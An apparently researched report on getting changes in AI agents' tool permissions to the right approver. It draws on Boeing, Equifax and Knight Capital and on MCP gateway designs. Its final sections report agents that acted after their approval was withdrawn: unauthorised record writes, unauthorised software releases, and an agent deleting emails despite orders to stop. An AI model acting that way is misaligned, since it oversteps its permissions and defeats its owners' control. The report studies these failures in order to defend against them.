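*The New Change Management*, by the technology analyst firm Forrester, reports that effective change management was strongly correlated with keeping services available, but that sending every change to a board was not correlated with better availability or fewer failures. Large organisations may also make dozens or even hundreds of changes a day, according to O'Reilly's *Optimizing change management (phase 3)*, and a weekly meeting can't properly review that many.

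DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends that a colleague review each change during development and that automated tests catch as many problems as possible. The colleague's review still satisfies rules that forbid people to approve their own changes. The board is left to keep teams informed and decide business trade-offs, such as whether to accept more risk for an earlier launch.

### Are agent permissions different?

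Someone who wants strict approval for agents could reply that a new permission is not a code release. DORA counted a change as failed if it degraded a service and somebody had to repair it. By that measure, the connector's update succeeds, because every email still goes out. The harm would come later, when the agent sends an invoice to a stranger, and repairing the software wouldn't bring it back. A survey of failed releases can't show whether approval prevents that kind of harm.

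The reviewers' authority also differs. Programmers who review each other's code usually work for the organisation that will run it. The connector's engineers work for its maker, so however carefully they reviewed the update, they can't decide for the firm that its clients' invoices may go to outsiders. The firm's approval supplies that decision.

This reply is right about who must decide, but it doesn't justify sending every change to a committee. Approvers far from the work may misjudge an agent's tools as easily as a code release, and delays can build up in the same way. If the partner reviewed tool updates once a quarter, the change involving outside addresses might be one line among dozens. Useful fixes would also wait. For example, DBHub's later version closed a gap that had let an agent alter a database in read-only mode, and an operator that held back the update would have left that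 gap open.

The evidence best supports automating the checks on ordinary updates and requiring the partner's approval only for new authority over other people's data or money. The partner should see each of those changes promptly and separately, with an explanation from the maintainer. DORA's board similarly weighs business risk and leaves code review to the engineers. No study has yet compared these arrangements for agents.

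### An inventory of agents and their owners

An operator needs an inventory before it can send a notice to the right person. The inventory should list each agent's tools, model and permissions, the owner who decides about changes, and a deputy. The inventory should also be searchable by tool, since a supplier will name the connector in its notice, not the firm's agents. If the debt-collection agent and another agent use the same connector, one search should find both agents and their owners.

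Bills of materials for AI cover part of this. Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) quotes a 2023 statement by CISA that software bills of materials should include AI models and what they depend on, including data. In May 2026, cyber security agencies from the G7 countries agreed on the minimum contents of a bill of materials for AI. Under their voluntary guidelines (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026), it should list the version and hash of each model, the tools the system uses, the outside services it connects to, and how data flows between them.

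If the accounting platform moved the firm's agent to a newer model, an up-to-date document of this kind would show the new version. It would probably not show the connector's update, because invoices would still go from the agent to an email service. It might also miss a change that let the agent edit the ledger. The guidelines include a general entry for security controls such as role-based access, but no entry for what an agent may do with each tool or for who is responsible at the customer.

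The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered adding a system's level of autonomy, which would help customers judge how much damage a compromised agent could do. The group recognised its importance but left it out, noting that countries might address it in different ways, including through safety requirements. CISA's general SBOM guidance of July 2026 adds no entries for AI.

Commercial products may go further. TechInformed's *CISA, G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements* lists Cisco, Wiz and Palo Alto Networks among the companies moving to help customers track agents, prompts and identities as well as models. An identity is the account an agent acts under, so an inventory that includes it could be linked to the agent's permissions. Microsoft's Entra already records a sponsor for an agent and automatically transfers that role when the sponsor leaves, but not when the sponsor is on holiday.

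### Notices that wait for an answer

MCP's change notice is machine-readable, but it contains too little for software to choose a recipient. A more useful notice from the connector's maker would contain:

- the name of the tool, with the version and hash of its old and new definitions
- each input that now accepts more, with an example of a newly possible call
- the date of the change, and how long the old version will remain available
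- the maker's signature.

The firm's host could check the notice against the definitions, then use the inventory to add the names of the affected agents and their owners. This list is a proposal, not an existing standard, but the maker already has all the information in it.

The host also needs to know whether the notice has reached anyone. An operator could reuse the method of on-call services such as PagerDuty, which alert engineers to outages. The service alerts one person and, if that person doesn't acknowledge the alert within a set time, alerts the next person on the list. This makes it clear whose job it is to respond, whereas an email to the whole office lets everyone assume that someone else is dealing with it.

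When a change needs approval, the operator should set one time limit for acknowledging the notice and a second for making the decision, like the one in NIST's extension of CM-3. Without the second limit, the partner might tap "Got it" on the way into a meeting and then forget about the connector. If the partner misses either limit, the notice should go to a deputy who has the partner's authority, not to the maintainer.

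Operators can use the ticketing and paging software that IT departments already have to get a person to acknowledge a change. MCP doesn't provide this, since its acknowledgements pass only between programs. GitHub's permission requests come closer, because an owner who never opens the email hasn't agreed to the new permissions.

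## What has happened when a notice reached the wrong people?

A company can truthfully report that it sent a notice even though the person who had to act never saw it or had no reason to read it. Official investigators have documented this in detail in three cases: the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, the theft of personal data from Equifax in 2017, and a software error that cost the stockbroker Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. None involved an AI agent, but the Boeing case is closest to the bookkeeping firm's problem because a system gained new powers after someone had approved a narrower version.

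### Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, which tended to make its nose pitch up in a tight, high-speed turn that pilots perform in certification tests but not on passenger flights. Boeing corrected this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. As first designed, MCAS could activate only in that turn, at about 60% to 80% of the speed of sound.

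The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had to decide whether the aircraft was airworthy and how much extra training pilots of the older 737 would need. Different groups, with separate staff and managers, made these decisions, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, a 2021 settlement in which Boeing accepted a detailed statement of facts. The Aircraft Evaluation Group, called the training group here, set the required training, from Level A to Level E. A pilot could complete Level B in a few hours on a tablet, while Level D generally meant time in a flight simulator. Boeing wanted Level B at most, because cheap training would make the aircraft more attractive to airlines that already flew 737s.

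The agreed facts give this sequence:

1. In June 2015, Boeing employees told the training group that MCAS worked only in the high-speed turn.
2. Boeing later extended MCAS to speeds of about Mach 0.2 to 0.8, nearly the aircraft's whole range, including the speeds around take-off and landing. It told FAA staff who judged airworthiness, but not the training group.
3. On 16 August 2016, the training group provisionally chose Level B, still relying on the old description.
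4. On 15 November 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot noticed in a simulator that MCAS was operating at low speed. His team was responsible for keeping the training group informed.
5. A week later, and again in January 2017, he asked the group to delete MCAS from its report because it lay outside normal flying.
6. In July 2017, the group published the report with Level B and no mention of MCAS. US airlines' manuals and training materials left it out too.

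The widening rule for tools would have caught this change, since the range from 0.2 to 0.8 doesn't fit inside the range from 0.6 to 0.8. The provisional approval also had a suitable condition, which the chief technical pilot described in an email as "assuming no significant systems changes to the airplane". But the condition could protect pilots only if someone told the training group that Boeing had broken it.

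The technical pilots were meant to inform the training group of the change, but nobody inside Boeing had told them about it, and they didn't know for three months after the provisional approval. After the simulator session, the chief technical pilot wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because no one had told them.

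The two pilots did not pass the message on. Boeing admitted that they understood it was their job to correct the group's mistake and that they deliberately withheld the information. They may have been trying to protect Level B. In 2014, the colleague had written that nothing could be allowed to jeopardise it, and the chief technical pilot had written that he would be blamed if Boeing lost it. Five days before the simulator session, he warned that telling regulators about a difference in another part of the flight controls would be a "huge threat" to the training decision. The U.S. Department of Justice put Boeing's savings from avoiding simulator training at $243.6 million, based on the company's estimate.

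#### Had Boeing told the FAA?

In October 2019, Boeing said it had told regulators "multiple times" about the wider role of MCAS. It also said FAA staff had watched the expanded system in test flights between August 2016 and January 2017, the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Boeing's statement is compatible with the agreed facts, because some people at the FAA did know, although the training group did not.

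The division inside the FAA was also less clear-cut than the agreed facts suggest, because the news had failed to reach some engineers on the airworthiness side too. Department of Transportation OIG (2020), the inspector general's office that audits the FAA, compiled a timeline of the certification. It found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training said they did not, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS* adds that the FAA official who agreed to remove MCAS from the flight manual thought the system still had its original design.

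People can be briefed on a change and still misunderstand it. In *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight*, Gates (2021) reports that the inspector general later found Boeing had mentioned the expansion in briefings but played down its significance. The FAA relied on Boeing to identify significant changes from earlier models, and Boeing had not identified MCAS as one.

FAA staff who knew about the change could also have told the training group. That would have been easier if the group had written down the exact assumptions behind its approval. A flight tester who saw MCAS operate at low speed could then have checked this against a written statement that Level B assumed high-speed use only. In its final report, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded that both Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. It recommended, among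 other things, that the training group formally document its approvals, and it lists that recommendation as still open.

#### The criminal cases

Prosecutors charged the chief technical pilot with fraud in 2021. His lawyer had argued that the chat contained no lie, that the simulator wasn't behaving like the real aircraft, and that the pilot believed the plane was safe. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022. Boeing's admissions don't bind the pilot, and no court has found that he committed a crime. The account of deliberate concealment therefore rests mainly on a settlement that Boeing had strong reasons to sign. The evidence that the training group didn't know is stronger, because the inspector general found it separately.

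Boeing itself never stood trial. Under the 2021 settlement, it agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, and prosecutors agreed to defer the charge of conspiring to defraud the United States. In 2024 they decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to build an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing again admitted the facts. It agreed to pay another $243.6 million penalty and another $444.5 million to the victims' families, and to spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety. In return, prosecutors asked the court to drop the charge. A federal judge dismissed it in November 2025, though he criticised the deal.

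#### Would the right notice have prevented the crashes?

In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing all 157. MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down before both crashes. The training group did not learn how widely the system operated until after the first crash.

If the training group had known in 2016, it might have required simulator training, or at least kept MCAS in the manuals, and pilots would have had a better chance of recognising what was happening. But telling the group would not have fixed MCAS, which a single faulty sensor could activate. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blames a series of failures, including technical design flaws,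 wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond, poor management and weak FAA oversight.

The second crash is also evidence that the missing notice wasn't the whole explanation, because Boeing and the FAA had warned airlines about the problem by then. Training might still have helped, since a written warning is much less than practice in a simulator. But the crash suggests that telling people about a dangerous change can't replace fixing it.

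### Equifax

On 8 March 2017, a US government cyber security team published a warning about Apache Struts, free software for building web applications. A flaw in it let attackers run commands on other people's servers. The credit bureau Equifax used Struts in a portal where consumers could dispute errors in their credit reports. Its security staff emailed the alert to more than 400 employees. Company policy allowed 48 hours to install a critical patch, but Equifax didn't patch the portal until August, after thieves had taken the data of at least 145.5 million people.

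Equifax officials told investigators that the alert didn't reach the people responsible for installing the patch because the recipient list was out of date, according to *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO. A Senate subcommittee's 2019 investigation found that the developer who knew Equifax used Struts was not on the list, and that the developer's manager was on it but did not forward the alert.

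The alert had therefore reached a senior executive who could have forwarded it to the right person. Equifax later dismissed the executive for not doing so, but a House committee noted in 2018 that nobody had told the executive to forward it. After an email to 400 people, it is easy to blame any one of them, because all of them were technically told.

If somebody had forwarded the email even in April, Equifax could still have closed the flaw before any data was stolen. Unidentified intruders found the vulnerable portal on 10 March, two days after the public warning, and confirmed that they could run commands on it, but they took no data. The theft began on 13 May, in what Equifax officials described as a separate incident.

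#### The list, the inventory and the scan

Equifax also had a safeguard that didn't depend on who read the email. About a week after the warning, it scanned its network for the flaw, but the scan missed the portal. The Senate subcommittee found that Equifax had no complete inventory of its IT systems. With a complete inventory, the security team could have looked up every server that used Struts, sent the alert to the people in charge of each, and checked that the scan covered them all.

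The missing inventory therefore matters more than the developer's absence from the list. Adding the developer would probably have led to a patch this time, but the next flaw might have been in software that a different developer maintained. An inventory would have helped with both the email and the scan, but only if someone used it. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, later alleged that Equifax's security team ordered the patch within 48 hours but never checked whether anyone had installed it.

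The misdirected alert helps explain how the thieves got into Equifax's network, but other failures let them take so much data. Equifax had a device for inspecting network traffic, but a digital certificate the device needed had expired about ten months before the breach, so encrypted traffic passed through unchecked. The thieves also found unencrypted usernames and passwords, which let them move from the portal's three databases to 48 others. They ran about 9,000 queries and went unnoticed for about 76 days. When an administrator renewed the certificate, signs of the intrusion appeared, and Equifax soon took the portal offline.

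Much of this account comes from Equifax. GAO reviewed the company's documents and interviewed its officials but did not independently assess its security controls. An outdated mailing list is less embarrassing for a company to admit than not knowing what software it runs, which is another reason to give more weight to the Senate's findings on the inventory.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Part of this business went through an automated router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the markets. In July 2012, Knight prepared the router for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange, due to open on 1 August. The US securities regulator's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (SEC, 2013) describes what went wrong.

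The new code reused a switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Knight meant to replace Power Peg with the new code on all eight of the router's servers, but a technician missed one. The switch then activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. An agent can run into a similar problem when two releases of a tool carry out the same call differently.

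Power Peg had also become dangerous while it was out of use. It originally counted how many shares it had traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the software and didn't test Power Peg again. If anyone switched it on, it would keep trading after the order was filled.

#### Ninety-seven emails

The fault produced warnings before it did any serious damage. From about 8:01 a.m., as the router processed some customers' orders for pre-market trading, one of Knight's internal systems sent emails that referred to the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails to a group of employees before the market opened at 9:30. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them afterwards to diagnose the problem.

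Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them when they arrived. The wording can't have helped, because most readers would take "Power Peg disabled" as good news, or at least as confirmation that an old function was off. The message would worry only someone who knew that Power Peg should no longer have been on the servers.

The SEC describes the recipients only as a group of Knight personnel, so the emails may not have gone to the best people. But the SEC concluded that the emails gave Knight a chance to find and fix the fault before the market opened, and that a procedure for monitoring them could have prevented the losses.

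When the market opened, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server. Over about 45 minutes, the router turned them into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Senior staff noticed large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but their monitoring screen didn't display the limit and couldn't stop the trading. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them.

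While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began to run Power Peg too. The emails might have prevented this mistake, since they named the old function. Rolling back an agent's tool carries the same risk.

The unread emails were a missed opportunity rather than the cause of the loss. A second technician checking the installation could have spotted the missed server, but Knight had no written procedure requiring that check. An automatic limit on the firm's total exposure could have stopped the router even with the emails unread. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, according to the SEC (2013).

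### Four ways a notice can fail

The table matches the failures in these cases to things that could go wrong at the bookkeeping firm. The matches are only analogies, because aircraft certification takes years and involves a regulator, the Equifax alert concerned a flaw rather than a new capability, and Knight's emails reported an error.

| Failure | What happened | How it could happen at the bookkeeping firm | What would help |
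|---|---|---|---|
| Right organisation, wrong office | Some FAA airworthiness staff knew that Boeing had expanded MCAS, but the training group did not | The connector's maker tells the maintainer, who checks that emails still go out and doesn't mention the outside addresses to the partner | Send the notice to the person whose approval depended on the old version |
| Outdated recipient list | Equifax's alert missed the people responsible for the patch | The notice goes to a partner who retired in the spring | Look up the current owner in an inventory each time, and chase any notice that nobody acknowledges |
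| Right people, wrong kind of message | Knight's staff got 97 emails that nobody had designed as alerts | The partner gets a routine email reading "Tool list refreshed" | Send a separate request that names the new capability and asks for a decision |
| A messenger with a reason to stay silent | Boeing admitted that two of its pilots withheld the change from the training group | A consultant who promised the firm a maintenance-free agent notices the outside addresses and keeps quiet | Have the host compare the definitions and tell the partner directly |

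We can't tell from three cases how often any of these failures occurs. These cases are famous because the consequences were terrible or very expensive, and they are documented in detail because governments investigated them. When a notice goes to the wrong employee, who then passes it on to the right one, usually nobody writes a report.

These cases are more useful for testing proposed remedies. Requiring an acknowledgement, for example, would help with an outdated list, because a retired partner won't reply. It would not help if the notice went to the wrong office, because an acknowledgement is useful only if it comes from the person who has to decide. It could even make matters worse, since the maintainer would promptly acknowledge the connector's update and the maker would then have proof that the firm knew. Boeing could similarly point to FAA staff who had watched the expanded MCAS in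 flight.

Sending the notice to more people does not reliably solve the problem either. Equifax's alert went to more than 400 employees but not to the developer. A wider list might have included that developer, but it would also have sent more people an alert irrelevant to their work.

A messenger who prefers to stay silent is harder to guard against, because that person may also know the most about the change. The consultant at the bookkeeping firm could be honest and still say nothing, because someone who has promised that an agent will need no further attention can easily persuade themselves that one more email option is too minor to mention.

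The firm can depend less on any one messenger if it arranges for news of a change to reach the partner by two independent routes, such as the maker's notice and an alert from the host's own comparison of the definitions. At least one route should bypass everyone who benefits from leaving the old approval in place. In Boeing's case, the technical pilots' silence would have mattered much less if FAA flight testers had also been responsible for reporting changes to the training group.

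Software gives the firm an advantage that the FAA's training group didn't have. If the host puts the email tool on hold whenever its range of inputs expands, a lost notice leaves the connector limited or switched off, and somebody will eventually ask why. The training group's approval, by contrast, stayed in force until someone objected, and the people who didn't know about the change had no reason to object.

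## How fast must a notice arrive, and what may the agent do meanwhile?

If the bookkeeping firm's host puts the email tool on hold after the connector's update, the partner can decide after a week's holiday, and no invoice will have gone to a stranger in the meantime. If the host lets the agent use the new version immediately, even a notice within the hour may be too late.

The deadline for a notice depends on what the agent may do while the approver decides. The agent might use the new capability immediately, keep working under its old permissions, lose the tool entirely, or get the new capability for a limited time.

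### The cost of waiting

When the new capability is live during the wait, the expected number of unapproved uses is

U = r × (t_detect + t_deliver + t_decide)

Here r is how often the agent uses the new capability. The three times are how long it takes to detect the change, deliver the notice to the approver, and get the approver's decision.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. The firm's agent sends five emails per working hour to staff. After the update, it also sends one email every two hours to an outside address, so r is 0.5 per hour. A monitoring program detects the change after two working hours, the partner reads the notice two hours later, and the decision takes another twelve. In those 16 hours, the agent sends eight unapproved emails.

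Instant delivery of the notice would reduce the eight outside emails to seven. A partner who decided in four hours instead of twelve would reduce them to four. Most of the exposure comes from waiting for the decision, so a faster notice alone achieves little here. Detection matters most when nobody is checking for changes. If the firm learns of the update only at a quarterly review 60 working days later, the agent will already have sent about 240 outside emails.

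The formula also gives a deadline. If the firm would tolerate at most one unapproved email, it has two hours for all three stages, and the monitoring program alone takes the full two hours. No human approver could meet the deadline for a system as fast as Knight Capital's faulty router, which made roughly 1,500 trades a second.

Assuming a steady rate can understate the risk, because an agent that reads a planted instruction could send fifty invoices in the first minute. U is also only a count of uses, so it doesn't measure the harm each one does.

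If the host compares every new definition with the approved one before the model can use it, and the old limits hold, U is zero however slowly the notice travels. The cost is then lost work. With the same numbers, and no delay for detection, the wait lasts 14 hours:

| While the partner decides, the agent | Unapproved outside emails | Emails that staff must send themselves or delay |
|---|---|---|
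| Uses the new capability at once | 8 | None |
| Keeps the old grant | 0 | 7 to outsiders |
| Loses the tool | 0 | 7 to outsiders and 70 to staff |
| Uses the new capability for 4 hours, then returns to the old grant | 2 | 5 to outsiders |

Keeping the old grant is clearly best for this update. Going without the seven outside emails hardly matters, since the firm managed without them the week before. But someone has to enforce the old limits, and many products can't do that for a changed tool; they can only switch it off.

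### Chrome disables the whole extension

Web browsers have dealt with this problem for years, because extensions update themselves and can ask for more access each time. According to Chromium's *Extension Permissions*, which documents the open-source code behind Google's Chrome browser, Chrome records every permission that the user has ever granted an extension and not revoked. When an update arrives:

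1. Chrome works out which warnings the new version's required permissions would produce.
2. It compares them with the warnings for the permissions already granted.
3. If the new version has greater privileges, Chrome disables the extension and notifies the user.
4. The user can accept the new permissions and switch the extension back on.

Chrome lets extensions add some permissions without asking the user. Permission to store data produces no warning, because Chromium considers it relatively harmless. An extension that can already read every google.com site can add maps.google.com, because the old permission covers the new one. This is similar to the widening rule for tools, except that Chrome compares the warnings a person would read.

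If an update drops a permission, the extension loses it automatically. But the permission stays on the granted list, so a later version can regain it without asking the user. If a firm copied this design, it might approve outside addresses for a connector, and the connector's maker could remove them after complaints and restore them a year later without asking the firm again.

The pause can lose a supplier many users. Maddock's *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions* describes an update that asked to control websites' access to features including the camera, microphone and location, although the developer only wanted to open two pop-up windows. The extension lost 50,000 users in a few days, compared with about 700 uninstalls on an average day. Maddock suspects most of them had not used it for some time, in which case the number overstates how much work the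 pause interrupted. The pause may also have worked as intended, since people had good reason to refuse such a broad permission.

Maddock withdrew the requirement and made the permission optional, so the extension requests it only when a user needs the feature. Chrome never disables an extension for adding an optional permission, and users who refuse it keep the extension's other features. The connector's maker could do something similar by leaving the "send" tool unchanged and adding a separate tool for outside addresses. A host could then withhold the new tool while queries to the firm's staff went out as usual.

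### Gateways and frozen tool lists

Several gateways apply a similar pause to agents' tools. MCPProxy pins each tool's name, description and input schema. According to MCPProxy's *MCPX_QUARANTINE_TOOL_CHANGED*, the gateway checks them again whenever it reconnects to or polls a server. If anything has changed, the gateway hides the tool from the agent and returns an error for any call to it. The server's other tools keep working. A reviewer can compare the old and new definitions side by side before approving the change. An operator can also set the gateway to approve all future changes from a given server, which again lets the agent use new capabilities at once.

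In *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits describes a gateway it built. The gateway blocks a new or changed tool until the user has reviewed it by hand. If the server's general instructions to the model change, the gateway blocks the entire server, which is reasonable because the model may apply those instructions to every tool.

MintMCP's *Tool change notifications* describes a gateway with a choice of policies. Under one, a new tool is available immediately and an alert goes to chosen Slack channels. An administrator can later acknowledge the change, but this only records that someone looked at it. Under the stricter policy, a new tool stays off until an administrator enables it. A changed tool, such as the firm's "send" tool, also triggers an alert, but MintMCP documents the hold only for new tools, so an operator should check whether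 changed tools are held too.

In the firm's case, MCPProxy and the Trail of Bits program would also stop the ordinary emails to staff (the third row of the table). ChatGPT comes closer to keeping the old grant. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, once an administrator has approved a server for a company's workspace, ChatGPT uses a "frozen" snapshot of its tools and inputs. The supplier's later changes don't affect the snapshot until an administrator reviews and publishes them. Old calls may keep working if the new version still accepts them, as the connector's new version would.

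The software behind a tool can change even when the agent's tool list is frozen. In *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum about published apps, one reply explains that OpenAI locks the tool list while calls still go to the live server. The model would have only the old definition of the email tool, but the connector would accept a call containing an outside address. The firm would still need its gateway or email provider to enforce the old limit.

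ChatGPT's hold also comes without a notice. OpenAI states that it doesn't proactively tell administrators when an app needs review, and that error messages don't prompt users to update. Shay-NoodleSeed complains in *MCP App updates / notification* that after an update an app "simply stops working" and many users assume it is broken. Nothing unapproved happens, but the work stays undone until the right person learns there is a decision to make. The notice needs to arrive before the missing work becomes a problem, which might mean within a week for a feature the firm has never used and within an hour for a tool it relies on.

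### Allowing a capability for a limited time

A temporary grant suits work that can't wait for a full decision. Chrome's activeTab permission, for example, lets an extension act on one browser tab until the user closes the tab or moves to another page. Tying a permission to a task like this is often safer than granting it for a set number of hours. The partner could let the agent write to one landlord about one disputed bill, after which the old limit would return.

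When the time runs out, the agent must go back to the old grant. If the new capability became permanent because nobody had objected, a notice lost in the partner's inbox would have the same effect as an approval.

Time limits can also set a minimum wait before anyone adopts a release. Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing updates to the components a program uses, now waits at least three days after most releases before proposing them. In September 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages, which together have more than 2 billion downloads a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* recounts that the malicious versions were live for roughly two hours before the community caught them. A three-day wait would have kept them out of Dependabot's proposals.

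This wait gives other people time to discover that a release is malicious. It helps much less when a legitimate update expands what a tool can do. After three days, the connector's update would still let invoices go to strangers, and nobody at the firm would have agreed to it. GitHub also acknowledges that waiting does little against a backdoor that stays dormant. For a remote service, the operator usually can't delay the release, because the supplier decides which version runs.

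### Security fixes that also widen a tool

Waiting is dangerous when the release fixes a flaw attackers already know about. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) exempts security updates from the delay for this reason. Intruders found Equifax's vulnerable portal two days after the public warning, so a three-day hold on that patch would have been too long.

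It is unclear whether the exemption applies when one release both fixes a flaw and adds a capability. For the email connector, the firm can accept the fix as an emergency change while its email provider keeps blocking outside recipients.

Sometimes a firm can't limit a tool's new access from outside the tool. Suppose the firm runs a document tool on its own computer, an update that fixes a serious flaw also lets the tool read every folder instead of one, and the firm has no way to restrict the folders itself. The firm can avoid both risks by switching the tool off and having staff open documents by hand for a day. If the work can't stop, the firm has to weigh the chance that someone exploits the flaw while the update awaits approval against the harm the agent could do with the extra folders. Any emergency approval should expire within a day or so, and the tool should then switch off unless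 the partner renews the approval.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires security fixes to be released separately from new features "where technically feasible", according to Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements*. Separate releases would prevent most of these dilemmas.

### Withdrawals should take effect first

When a client cuts off the agent's access to its bank statements, the access should end immediately and the notices should follow. If the withdrawal had to wait for the partner's approval, the agent would keep reading the statements in the meantime, against the client's wishes.

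The two kinds of mistake also differ in how easily the firm can undo them. A client can restore access it withdrew by accident, and the firm can then match the payments left unmatched. But if the firm allows outside emails by accident, it can't recall an invoice that a stranger has read. Consistent with this, GitHub and Chrome remove a dropped permission without asking anyone. The Trail of Bits program's tests, published on the MCP directory Glama, check that a removed tool also disappears without a new approval.

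The host should treat a tool's removal as a widening when it takes away a safeguard. For example, the connector might drop a tool that checked recipients against a list of known addresses.

Even a withdrawal that needs no approval takes time to reach the software that enforces it. Microsoft says that an access token, which lets a program use a service such as Exchange email, lasts an hour by default. A program can keep using its token after an administrator has disabled the account. Microsoft's Entra system can therefore signal some services directly to stop accepting an account's tokens. Microsoft aims for an almost immediate response to critical events such as a disabled account, but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. Changes to group membership or access policies can take up to a day to take effect, unless an administrator also revokes the user's sessions. The faster method does not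 cover guest accounts, which an outside bookkeeper might well have.

The exposure calculation applies here too, with the agent's rate of use multiplied by the delay in enforcement. If an agent read bank statements 12 times an hour, it could read them 12 more times before a one-hour token expired, three more times during a 15-minute delay, and 288 more times during a full-day delay. Restoring access also takes time, as Exchange typically needs 35 to 40 minutes to recognise an account after an administrator re-enables it.

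After a withdrawal, the maintainer still needs the notice to learn which tasks the agent left half-finished. But the notice can arrive an hour late without letting the agent do anything it shouldn't.

### When approval ends in the middle of a task

An agent often reads an approval, prepares an action, and carries it out later. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested what happens when the approval ends before the agent acts. Five models each worked through 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change to a service's records. Their instructions allowed the change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held.

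After the agent's first preparation or write, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something the approval depended on. In some runs the agent received no signal. In others it received a notice with the result of its preparation, or could use a tool to check the approval's status at any time. Each model had 36 runs with each kind of signal. The table shows how many runs ended with the task completed through an unauthorised action when nothing except the agent itself could block the action.

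| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which it used the status tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |

Fable's numbers leave out runs that its provider refused to answer.

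With the status tool, GPT's unauthorised completions fell from 25 to 2, because it nearly always checked. Sonnet used the same tool in a third of its runs and improved much less. A notice worked better for every model, since it didn't depend on the agent checking.

The results without a signal make the models' behaviour look worse than it was. In 22 of the 36 runs, the agent could not discover the change, so any completion counted as unauthorised. But in the other 14, it could have found out by rereading the records, and GPT still went ahead in eight of them. The tasks were also synthetic, and each model did each task only once under each set of conditions.

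GPT did not keep checking for approval in longer work. Santos-Grueiro also had agents fix bugs in real software and publish the result, with instructions that named a command for checking approval. In 12 runs by GPT, Fable and Sonnet, the owner silently withdrew approval to publish to the live version. None of the agents checked before first trying to publish, and a protected publishing service refused their attempts. When the service did not check the approval, all 12 corresponding runs ended in an unauthorised release. The code passed its tests every time, so a measure of task success would have counted these runs as successful.

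### Why telling the agent is not enough

A notice can arrive after the agent has already acted. In 12 of Qwen's 15 unauthorised completions in the notice runs, the model sent the final write together with the preparation, before any notice could reach it. Some software, such as the widely used agent-building toolkit LangChain, can also leave the model no chance to react, because it can pause for a person's approval and then run the tool without consulting the model or rereading the records. In the runs that tested this, all 28 writes went through after the facts behind them had changed.

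An agent can also receive an instruction and lose it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes a report by Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, that an OpenClaw agent tried to delete her emails despite repeated commands to stop. When the software condensed the agent's working memory, the agent had lost her instruction to ask for approval. She had to shut it down on the computer it was running on.

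A more reliable approach is to check permission at the moment of action. Suppose the agent reads at 10:00 that a client allows its invoices to go to a landlord, the host checks again at 10:01, the client withdraws permission at 10:02, and the email leaves at 10:03. Both checks were correct when they happened, but the email still went out without permission. The service that carries out the action has to check permission and act in one indivisible step, so that no withdrawal can fall between the two. In tests with separate services for approvals and records, a recheck just before the write caught approvals that had already ended but missed every withdrawal that came after the recheck, while the indivisible check caught both.

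The service also has to find one complete approval for the exact action. Suppose the client approves sending version 7 of an invoice, corrects the invoice, approves version 8, and then withdraws the second approval. A check that looks separately for a live approval and the current version would find the approval for version 7 and send version 8, which nobody now approves. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories about such mismatches in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered what the product did. In the other five, the product relied on an approval given before something changed, for example a script that someone rewrote. Thirteen of the 17 concern OpenClaw, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere.

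An indivisible check is harder when one organisation holds the approval and another carries out the action. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a single-use pass for one exact action, which the approval service issues and the acting service uses up as it carries out the action. An unused pass stays valid after approval is withdrawn until it expires, so its lifetime should be short. If the firm's agent sent one outside email every two hours and each pass lasted ten seconds, at most about one withdrawal in 700 would come too late to stop an email. With an ordinary one-hour token, about half of withdrawals would come too late.

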